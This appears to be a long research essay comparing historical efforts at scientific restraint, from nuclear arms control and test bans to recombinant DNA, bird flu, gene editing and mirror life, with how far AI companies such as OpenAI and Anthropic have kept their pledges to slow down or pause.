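In March 1946 a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, named after the two officials who oversaw it. The consultants thought inspectors alone could not stop a country from diverting uranium from power stations to bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread these plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs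 and factories in stages.

The plan relied heavily on "denaturing", or mixing nuclear fuel with other isotopes so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it. Other scientists immediately doubted that this would work, and later experience supported them.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan, but the 75-year-old financier refused to be a mere "messenger boy". That June, Baruch told the United Nations that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He had added swift punishment for violators to the plan and removed the great powers' right to veto the punishment. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding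 whether to play.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy theirs within three months of it taking effect. Each government would punish its own violators. Baruch's plan would have opened the Soviet Union to inspection before the United States gave up its bombs, while Gromyko's would have disarmed the United States before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb. That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

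Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that the negotiations faced more than enough obstacles to fail, whoever conducted them. Stalin had fully committed to building a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet Union. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for many years and saw little reason to trade it away. Scientists had given them better forecasts of how long it would last, but General Groves used his control of secret information to promote his own, much longer estimate.

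Zaidi and Dafoe doubted that even a better-informed government would have reached an agreement. They thought success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status or leaders far more worried about an arms race. Their study relies mostly on American records, so it is more reliable on American motives than on Soviet ones.

The scientists deserve some credit for the plan, because Oppenheimer did much of the drafting and their warnings made a radical idea respectable. But the offer required very little restraint from the United States at first. It kept making bombs throughout the negotiations, and less than three weeks after Baruch's speech it exploded one over a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

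### From nine bombs to 31,255

The United States had nine nuclear weapons in 1946 and 299 in 1950, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). Between 1946 and 1967, it doubled in less than two years on average.

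Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, attributed the stockpile's growth to rivalry between the armed services, a belief that better technology would bring security, and an idea of deterrence so flexible that it could justify any weapon. One general told Congress in the 1950s that the Army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons. Norris thought all such totals were arbitrary. He also described the physicist Isidor Rabi, who had advised Oppenheimer during the war, returning to Los Alamos decades later. As he was driven past building after building, Rabi said that the scientists had never intended this.

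### Fallout

The scientists had warned mainly about a future war, but it was testing that finally made nuclear weapons an everyday worry. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini exploded with two and a half times the expected force. Its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September.

Fallout could also harm people far from any test site. It contains strontium-90, which behaves like calcium and passes from grass to cows, then through milk into children's bones. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them. Their first results, published in 1961, showed that levels had risen as testing increased.

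In January 1958, Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, presented the United Nations with a petition against nuclear testing that more than 9,000 scientists had signed. Pauling had turned down Oppenheimer's invitation to run the chemistry work at Los Alamos, so he criticized the bomb without having helped build it.

In 1958 the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who was still designing nuclear weapons, estimated that every megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually cause about 10,000 deaths. He assumed that even a tiny dose of radiation carries a tiny risk, then added up that risk across the world's population over thousands of years. In 1961 he urged Nikita Khrushchev not to resume testing, and Khrushchev told him to leave politics to politicians. Sakharov went back to work and helped design a bomb of about 50 megatons. The Soviet Union tested it that October, and by his 1958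 estimate the explosion would eventually kill about half a million people.

Khrushchev's decision ended a voluntary testing moratorium that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had observed for nearly three years, since late 1958. The moratorium was the superpowers' first substantial restraint on nuclear weapons. American scientific advisers had helped make it possible by persuading President Eisenhower that other countries could detect most tests. But no treaty bound the three countries, and in 1962 the superpowers carried out more tests than in any previous year.

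### Why the Soviet Union changed its mind

In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. The Soviet Union refused, but less than a year later it agreed to almost the same terms after about ten days of negotiation in Moscow. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect in October 1963, banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

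Scientists had been campaigning against tests for years, so their advocacy can't easily explain why the Soviet answer changed in those eleven months. The public was also already alarmed about fallout by 1962, and Soviet citizens had little power over Khrushchev. The most obvious new event was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy and Khrushchev both seem to have wanted an agreement more after it. But the Soviet Union was also breaking with China, which was building its own bomb, and both superpowers had just finished long series of tests.

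The fright was not enough to produce a ban on all tests. Kennedy and Khrushchev discussed including underground tests, but these are harder to tell from earthquakes, so a ban would have required inspections, and the two leaders could not agree on how many. The Soviet Union would allow two or three inspections a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. Either leader could reasonably have accepted the other's number if he thought another crisis might destroy his country.

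Public alarm better explains what the treaty covered. It dealt with the radioactive debris that parents were reading about, but let the weapons laboratories keep testing underground. Kennedy promised his military chiefs a vigorous programme of underground tests to win their support. The United States averaged about 45 tests a year from 1964 to 1970, nearly twice its average for 1951 to 1958. Between 1963 and the early 1990s, when the superpowers stopped testing, the United States carried out nearly 700 tests and the Soviet Union nearly 500.

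The treaty therefore protected public health but did little to slow the weapons buildup. Fallout declined sharply, although France, which had not signed, tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. The American stockpile grew by another 11 per cent between 1963 and its peak.

The scientists probably contributed most by making such a treaty practical. Early arms control plans required inspectors who could go anywhere at any time (Maurer, 2018), and the Baruch Plan had failed partly because of that demand. By 1963 scientists understood the effects of nuclear explosions well enough to detect atmospheric tests from outside a country's borders. Independent researchers had also measured fallout while the Atomic Energy Commission was playing down its dangers. Without that work, Kennedy and Khrushchev might still have wanted an agreement after the Cuban missile crisis, but they would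 have had more trouble finding one both could accept.

### Limits for everyone else

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 owed more to the great powers' interests. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Both superpowers wanted to prevent this, and the Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their nuclear materials. The five countries that had already tested a weapon could keep their weapons, and those that joined promised only to negotiate towards disarmament "in good faith".

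The inspections resemble the Franck Report's suggestion to keep account of every pound of uranium. This doesn't prove that the report influenced them, since anyone trying to control bombs would think of tracking the material they are made from. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The treaty probably helped, but so did American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own.

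| Limit | Took effect | Years after the Franck Report | American warheads that year | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary moratorium | 1958 | 13 | 7,345 | All tests, until 1961 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 1961 | 16 | 22,229 | Explosions in Antarctica, where nobody was testing |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 18 | 28,133 | Tests above ground and under water |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | nearly 25 | 26,008 | Mainly countries without the bomb |
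| First US-Soviet arms agreements | 1972 | 27 | 26,516 | Missile defences and launchers, but not warheads |

The first binding limit with much practical effect came 18 years after the Franck Report, and the superpowers took another nine years to limit any of their own nuclear forces. Even then, they could put more warheads on each missile, and the American stockpile grew by about 2,000 warheads in the next two years. The stockpile had earlier fallen from its 1967 peak, before any treaty limited it, because the United States was retiring old weapons faster than it built new ones.

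### Advisers and outsiders

Scientists who had left weapons work did best when they could take a clear demand to the public. They won civilian control of atomic energy in 1946, and Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos, later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control in private. As outsiders, they could speak freely but had little influence over what governments offered each other. When Truman appointed Baruch, many of the scientists were dismayed but could do nothing about it.

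Scientists who advised from within could write the proposals themselves, as Oppenheimer did in 1946, and could tell a president whether a treaty was enforceable. Their influence depended on leaders wanting to hear from them. Truman kept Oppenheimer at a distance after a meeting in October 1945 in which Oppenheimer said he had blood on his hands, and later called him a "cry-baby scientist". Advisers could also weaken other people's warnings, as Oppenheimer did when he helped reject the demonstration and then discouraged Teller from circulating the petition. Sakharov had more success after Khrushchev rebuked him. In 1962 he passed a colleague's suggestion to a minister that the Soviet Union accept a test ban that still allowed underground tests.

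Glenn Seaborg, a chemist who had helped to discover plutonium, rose higher in the government's nuclear program than any other member of the Franck committee, chairing the Atomic Energy Commission from 1961 to 1971. He supported the test ban and travelled to Moscow for the signing, and his commission also built the warheads that brought the American stockpile to its peak.

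## What followed biologists' warnings about their own experiments

Unlike the atomic scientists, who built the bomb before arguing for limits, biologists have sometimes stopped before anyone was hurt. In 1974 a group of them asked laboratories everywhere to postpone some of the most exciting experiments in their field, and the laboratories apparently did. Since then biologists have called for restraint over bird flu viruses, heritable gene editing and mirror-image bacteria. The results have varied a great deal, partly because some of these appeals asked scientists to give up much more than others.

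### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another and copy the result inside a bacterium. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so a laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect the people who worked with it and then spread. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned such an experiment with a monkey virus but put it off in 1971 after another biologist objected.

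Three years later, a committee of 11 scientists chaired by Berg published a warning in *Science*. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join the committee in deferring two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee advised caution with other animal DNA, but did not ask anyone to stop using it. Its members admitted that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

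Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic cloning technique, signed the appeal, agreeing to hold off on experiments they could have done. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records protests from many scientists but says that the moratorium was "universally observed". That is hard to prove, because nobody was inspecting laboratories. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal to a few physicists' 1939 request that colleagues stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. But those physicists wanted to continue their research in secret, whereas Berg's committee wanted the experiments to stop.

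The halt largely ended in February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They postponed a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, dates the end of the halt to 1976.

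Anyone who wanted NIH money had to follow the guidelines, but companies using their own money could ignore them. NIH started to relax the guidelines within three years and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Government scientists had tested one of the feared hazards directly. They put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. This test was a better reason to relax the rules than several years without an accident, which NASA's run of successful shuttle flights shows to be weak evidence of safety. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the whole alarm as a mistake.

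It also helped that Berg's committee wrote its letter about two years before Boyer, one of the signatories, had a company to run. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the new techniques had as yet "no practical application". But Stanford had already applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and in April 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, which set out to make human insulin in bacteria. A year later, a rival team at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material.

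### What Asilomar left out

The organisers of Asilomar limited the meeting to the risk of laboratory accidents. They left out social questions, such as whether anyone should alter human genes, and biological weapons, although the Soviet Union was starting to use the techniques under discussion in its secret weapons programme. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the participants as "an elite group of scientists, policymakers, and journalists". Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

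People outside biology soon asked for a say. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, including a nurse and a businessman who sold heating oil, to study them. Early in 1977 the panel let the work go ahead with some extra precautions. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, and none passed.

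Asilomar therefore supports both accounts of what warnings do. Within two years, scientists warned about their experiments, stopped them and accepted a rule with a penalty. The rule also made a law seem less necessary, much as Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model of self-regulation would predict. This did little harm because the danger turned out to be small, but the scientists who opposed the bills could not have been sure of that when they first raised the alarm. The narrow agenda probably also made agreement possible. The scientists settled how to handle bacteria in a few days, which would not have been long enough to decide whether to alter people genetically.

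### Bird flu in ferrets

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Fouchier told a reporter that his virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help someone misuse the research.

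On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on research that would make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. They also promised not to experiment with the live viruses they had already made, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). But they defended their research as safe and important, and said they were responding to "intense public debate" (Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025). Paul Keim, chair of the advisory board that wanted the details removed, was among those who promoted the pause (CIDRAP, *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*). Most of the warning therefore came from other people. The two teams had also finished the experiments that caused the controversy, so the pause affected only follow-up work.

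The 60-day pause lasted a year. In March 2012 the advisory board reversed its decision, voting unanimously to publish one paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish the other. That October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, argued that some countries now had suitable safety conditions and that the world needed the research to prepare for a pandemic. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013. A month later the US health department issued a framework for deciding whether to fund such experiments.

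The framework had seven criteria. Epstein thinks the most important was that the virus could plausibly arise in nature, which he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. If it couldn't, scientists would be creating a danger in order to study a disease that nobody would otherwise catch.

### The government stops the money

The government imposed the next halt. In 2014 American laboratories mishandled live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents involved a virus that scientists had made more dangerous, but they showed that the country's best laboratories could make elementary mistakes. One group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had properly assessed the risks. A rival group, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was safe and essential.

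That October the government stopped funding research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. This is often called gain-of-function research, though the term covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property. Agencies could make exceptions for urgent work. The pause lasted more than three years, until the health department adopted a new review process in December 2017.

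Over the next seven years, the department reviewed only four proposals. It approved two after changes, funded only the less dangerous part of the third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 respondents said their institutions did work that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, the kind of work the process was supposed to cover. Epstein suggested that either many respondents had misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review, and he found neither explanation reassuring. If the second is right, the review policy was decoupled from practice nationwide.

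A tighter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 120 days to replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came out on 28 July 2026, nearly 11 months late (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

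The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", some of which earlier rules allowed after review. If a project could become dangerous, an independent body must examine it first. Scientists still make the first judgement about their own work, but they must sign a statement about it, and the independent body can audit up to a quarter of the statements that report no danger. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Potentially dangerous research remains suspended until agencies have issued their own instructions, which are due by January 2027.

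Privately funded work is still legal. Institutions that take federal money have to report any such work they do with other money, but the government can only encourage everyone else to follow the policy. A full ban would need an act of Congress.

These rules are much stricter than those the flu researchers asked for, and the political pressure for them came largely from Covid-19. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) asserted that a laboratory incident had probably caused the pandemic, whereas Epstein wrote a month later that there was no definitive evidence either way. An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) objected that existing safeguards already supported safe science. The 2012 pause led to the first funding framework, whose structure later policies copied, but the outright ban took another 14 years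 and required a government that distrusted the researchers.

### Gene-edited babies

CRISPR, a tool scientists developed in 2012, made it much cheaper and easier to change DNA at a chosen point. If doctors used it on an embryo, the child would pass the change on to its descendants. In January 2015 Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, called a small meeting in California to discuss this. Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had both attended Asilomar, took part. Two months later the three and 15 others published an appeal in *Science* that strongly discouraged attempts to create gene-edited children for the time being. That December an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed.

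There was no penalty for ignoring these statements, and they left room for interpretation. The summit encouraged laboratory research on embryos and did not call for a formal moratorium. In 2017 a committee of the American national academies went further, concluding that clinical trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict conditions.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, although doctors already had a safe way to prevent a father from infecting his children at conception. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, and some had told him privately that he was making a mistake, but none of them spoke out publicly. Nearly everyone in the field condemned He afterwards, so a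 norm did exist, but nobody had felt responsible for enforcing it.

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It convicted him of practising medicine illegally, because China had no criminal law against heritable gene editing until one took effect in 2021. Dozens of other countries also forbid it, many under laws older than CRISPR. In the United States, Congress has since 2015 barred the drug regulator from considering applications to try it, through a budget clause that must be renewed every year. In 2019 Berg, Emmanuelle Charpentier (Doudna's co-inventor) and 16 others called for a global moratorium, but governments never agreed on one.

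For several years after He's conviction, hardly anyone openly tried to repeat his experiment. In 2025, start-ups took up the aim of editing embryos' genes. Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised about $30 million to study whether scientists could safely correct disease-causing genes in embryos. One of its founders, Lucas Harrington, had trained in Doudna's laboratory, and Sam Altman was among the investors. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, announced similar plans. Preventive said it would not go ahead unless research showed that the technique was safe. This roughly matches the first of the 2015 summit's two conditions, but laboratory research cannot meet the second, which was broad agreement in society.

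In May 2025 three organisations of gene-therapy scientists and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their members mostly treat patients with genetic changes that the patients' children will not inherit. They had little to gain from editing embryos, and a scandal over edited babies could damage their business. Commercial interest can therefore favour restraint when someone else makes the dangerous product.

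### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands, but life uses only one form of each. All known organisms build their DNA from "right-handed" parts and their proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every molecule. Evolution could not produce one because it works in small steps and could not reverse everything at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

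A group of scientists warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, but few people took much notice. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and European public funders supported related work (Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*). That same year the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy began to fund Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity problems, including mirror life. Someone on the foundation's biosecurity team had suggested looking into the subject, according to Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

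The second warning, published in December 2024, had 38 authors, some of whom had long hoped to make mirror bacteria. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and changed course after studying the risks, Common Dreams reported. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues wrote in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that most of them had at first doubted there was a serious danger.

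They argue that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems, which recognise and break down invaders by fitting molecules together, because a reversed molecule often won't fit. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted being cut into the fragments that immune systems detect, and haven't reliably triggered antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones. Mirror bacteria could still feed, because *E. coli* and many other species can live on nutrients that have no handedness. In the worst case, they would spread through soil, crops, animals and people with very little to stop them.

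Adamala and colleagues also rejected the solution that had worked at Asilomar, weakening the organism. A laboratory could make a mirror bacterium that depended on a nutrient not found in nature, but someone else could then fairly easily remove that dependence or build another bacterium without it. They recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria, even weakened ones, unless strong new evidence showed they were safe. They also asked for limits on two earlier steps, making a complete mirror genome and making a complete set of mirror proteins, but for no new restrictions on simpler mirror molecules, which last longer in the body than ordinary ones and could make useful drugs.

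No formal moratorium followed, but the work seems to have stopped. Several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life, and the signatories don't believe anyone is still pursuing it. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland in early 2026 that he was disappointed that no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium. The first rule with a penalty came that July, when a footnote in the American gain-of-function policy barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

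That is much quicker than the 18 years the Partial Test Ban Treaty took, but so far scientists have given up only a distant ambition and kept the research that might lead to drugs. Mirror life is probably still 10 to 30 years away, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, July 2026). The harder choices concern the steps towards it. For example, a mirror ribosome, a molecular machine for making mirror proteins, could make mirror drugs cheaper to produce but could also bring mirror bacteria much closer. Fady would rather nobody built one, but said he could accept it if no one ever put it in a cell.

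Some of the danger is also uncertain. The immune system recognises invaders partly by sugars that come in both forms across different species, so it might detect mirror bacteria better than the warning suggests. *Mirror Life* reports the argument of Alexander Titus, a biotechnology and policy writer, that frightening scenarios about new biology have repeatedly led to calls for bans while the predicted disasters never arrived. His argument is a fair warning against assuming the worst, but one of his examples is recombinant DNA, and scientists could test that danger in mice before they relaxed the rules. They can also test how immune cells react to mirror molecules, but if they released a mirror bacterium to see whether it spreads, nobody could undo the release.

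Two years after the warning, the people behind it do not think voluntary restraint will last. Several signatories wrote for Think Global Health that scientists' concerns "must now turn into durable policy". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened a working group to recommend how governments could do that.

### Why some halts held

A voluntary halt fails if even one laboratory breaks it, so it is less likely to hold in a large field. Suppose, with invented figures, that each laboratory has a 95 per cent chance of respecting a halt and that they all decide independently. Ten laboratories would all respect it 60 per cent of the time, but a hundred would do so less than 1 per cent of the time. Strong funders could offset this. If they stopped nine out of ten of the laboratories that wanted to break the halt, all hundred would comply 61 per cent of the time, about as often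 as ten laboratories without such funders.

Scientists don't decide independently, because they read the same journals and depend on one another for jobs and reviews. This helps to explain why so many observed the 1974 moratorium. But peer pressure did not stop He Jiankui, who worked quietly and expected to be admired.

| | Main source of money | Cost of holding back | Commercial stake at the time | Had anyone built it? |
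|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Government grants | Delay to some experiments | Very small, but growing within months | Some early versions |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Government grants | A year of follow-up work | Small | Yes, two teams |
| Heritable editing, 2015 | Universities and grants, later investors | Small for most scientists | Small until start-ups raised money | No |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Government grants and foundations | A distant ambition | Almost none | No |
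| Frontier AI, 2026 | Investors and customers | Revenue, and perhaps the lead | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Partly |

AI companies clearly meet only one of these conditions, which is that the community is small. Fewer organisations can train a frontier model than could join two pieces of DNA in 1974, and their leaders know one another well. That should make an agreement easier to reach, though not necessarily easier to verify.

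AI companies have no funder equivalent to NIH. Their investors want a return, and a company that lost one cautious investor could probably find another. Governments could try to use the supply of computer chips to impose conditions, since frontier models need enormous numbers of chips and very few companies can make the best ones. But a government would have to force chipmakers to turn down paying customers, whereas NIH could attach conditions to money it was giving away.

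AI companies also stand to lose far more from delay. The biologists of 1974 risked losing some months and perhaps a prize to a faster rival, and the moratorium was supposed to hold their rivals back too. An AI company that stopped for as long as the flu researchers did would probably lose its place among the leaders. None of the four biological cases tested a voluntary halt against commercial stakes as large as Anthropic's, though such stakes don't make restraint impossible. The examples of Genentech and Preventive suggest that even modest sums can change what scientists want to do.

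Whether AI's danger already exists depends on which danger we mean. Nobody has built superintelligence, so companies could in principle renounce it, as biologists have renounced mirror bacteria. But superintelligence has no clear boundary. A biologist can make a mirror drug without making a mirror organism, while an AI company expects to reach superintelligence by improving the product it already sells. The closest equivalent of a complete mirror genome may be AI that does the research for its own successor, and the leading companies are already well on the way to building it.

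The mirror-life case also makes Amodei's argument that the models of 2023 were too primitive for a pause to be useful look weaker. The scientists had no mirror organism to study, but they learned enough from mirror proteins and ordinary immunology to decide against building one. However, they could reason from well-tested biology, and there is no comparable science of how a superintelligent machine would behave.

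AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar in January 2017, when delay would have meant a much smaller sacrifice. OpenAI was a small nonprofit with nothing to sell, and Anthropic did not exist. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the moratorium letter, invited many of the field's leaders. Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and others endorsed the 23 principles that came out of the meeting. These included a call for developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but no request to postpone any experiment.

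## Have AI companies kept their promises to slow down?

Since the 2017 Asilomar meeting, where AI researchers did not ask anyone to postpone anything, the leading AI companies have promised to slow down or stop under certain conditions. They have kept many of their promises to publish documents and run tests, but they have been less reliable about promises to give up computing power or halt training, and they weakened some of these before the conditions arose. Yet in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on their most capable models, and Anthropic did so within a year of dropping its pledge to pause.

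### OpenAI's promises, 2018 to 2025

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. This is perhaps the most drastic promise any AI company has made. The charter says a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But OpenAI would decide whether the rival was careful enough and close enough, and would negotiate the terms case by case. Anthropic had a narrow lead by late 2026, and OpenAI went on competing with it. That doesn't prove OpenAI broke its word, because OpenAI could say that Anthropic had not met the conditions. Outsiders can hardly ever show that a company has broken a promise when the company itself decides whether the promise applies.

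In July 2023 OpenAI made a more measurable promise. It said that over four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to working out how to control AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the new team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it anything close to 20 per cent and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

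The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that the company had 100 units then and doubled its total every year. The 20 units promised to the team would be a fifth of the total in 2023 but just over 1 per cent in 2027.

OpenAI's main safety policy is its *Preparedness Framework*, which has two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

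In the same revision, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. These conditions limit the clause considerably, but the least careful developer can now affect how careful OpenAI promises to be. Anthropic had added a similar clause to its own policy six months earlier.

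### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first policy of its kind from an AI company. Modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, it set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. Anthropic committed to pausing if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. It later described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", as quoted by Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

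The pledge always had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that in such a case it would also press the US government to act. Both versions were in a footnote, and many readers of the policy thought the pledge was unconditional.

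Anthropic also made small changes to its rules. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, according to its version history (Anthropic (2026)). It thought these lapses posed minimal risk, and it doubled the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its next level, ASL-3, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Rushed tests may well be worse than late ones, but each time a requirement proved difficult, the company found a reason to relax it.

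The biggest revision took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved most of the demanding safeguards into the second list, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept the safeguards it already had and added a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a public risk report every three to six months.

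### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's main reason was the familiar argument that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections" would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund describe another reason, which is less flattering but perhaps more persuasive. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to take very expensive precautions or pause, so the company had an incentive to decide that the model had not crossed it. A company can be more candid about the danger when it no longer has to stop.

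The timing suggests that this incentive was becoming a problem. One of the old thresholds was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy took effect, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it. But it wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. The new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year.

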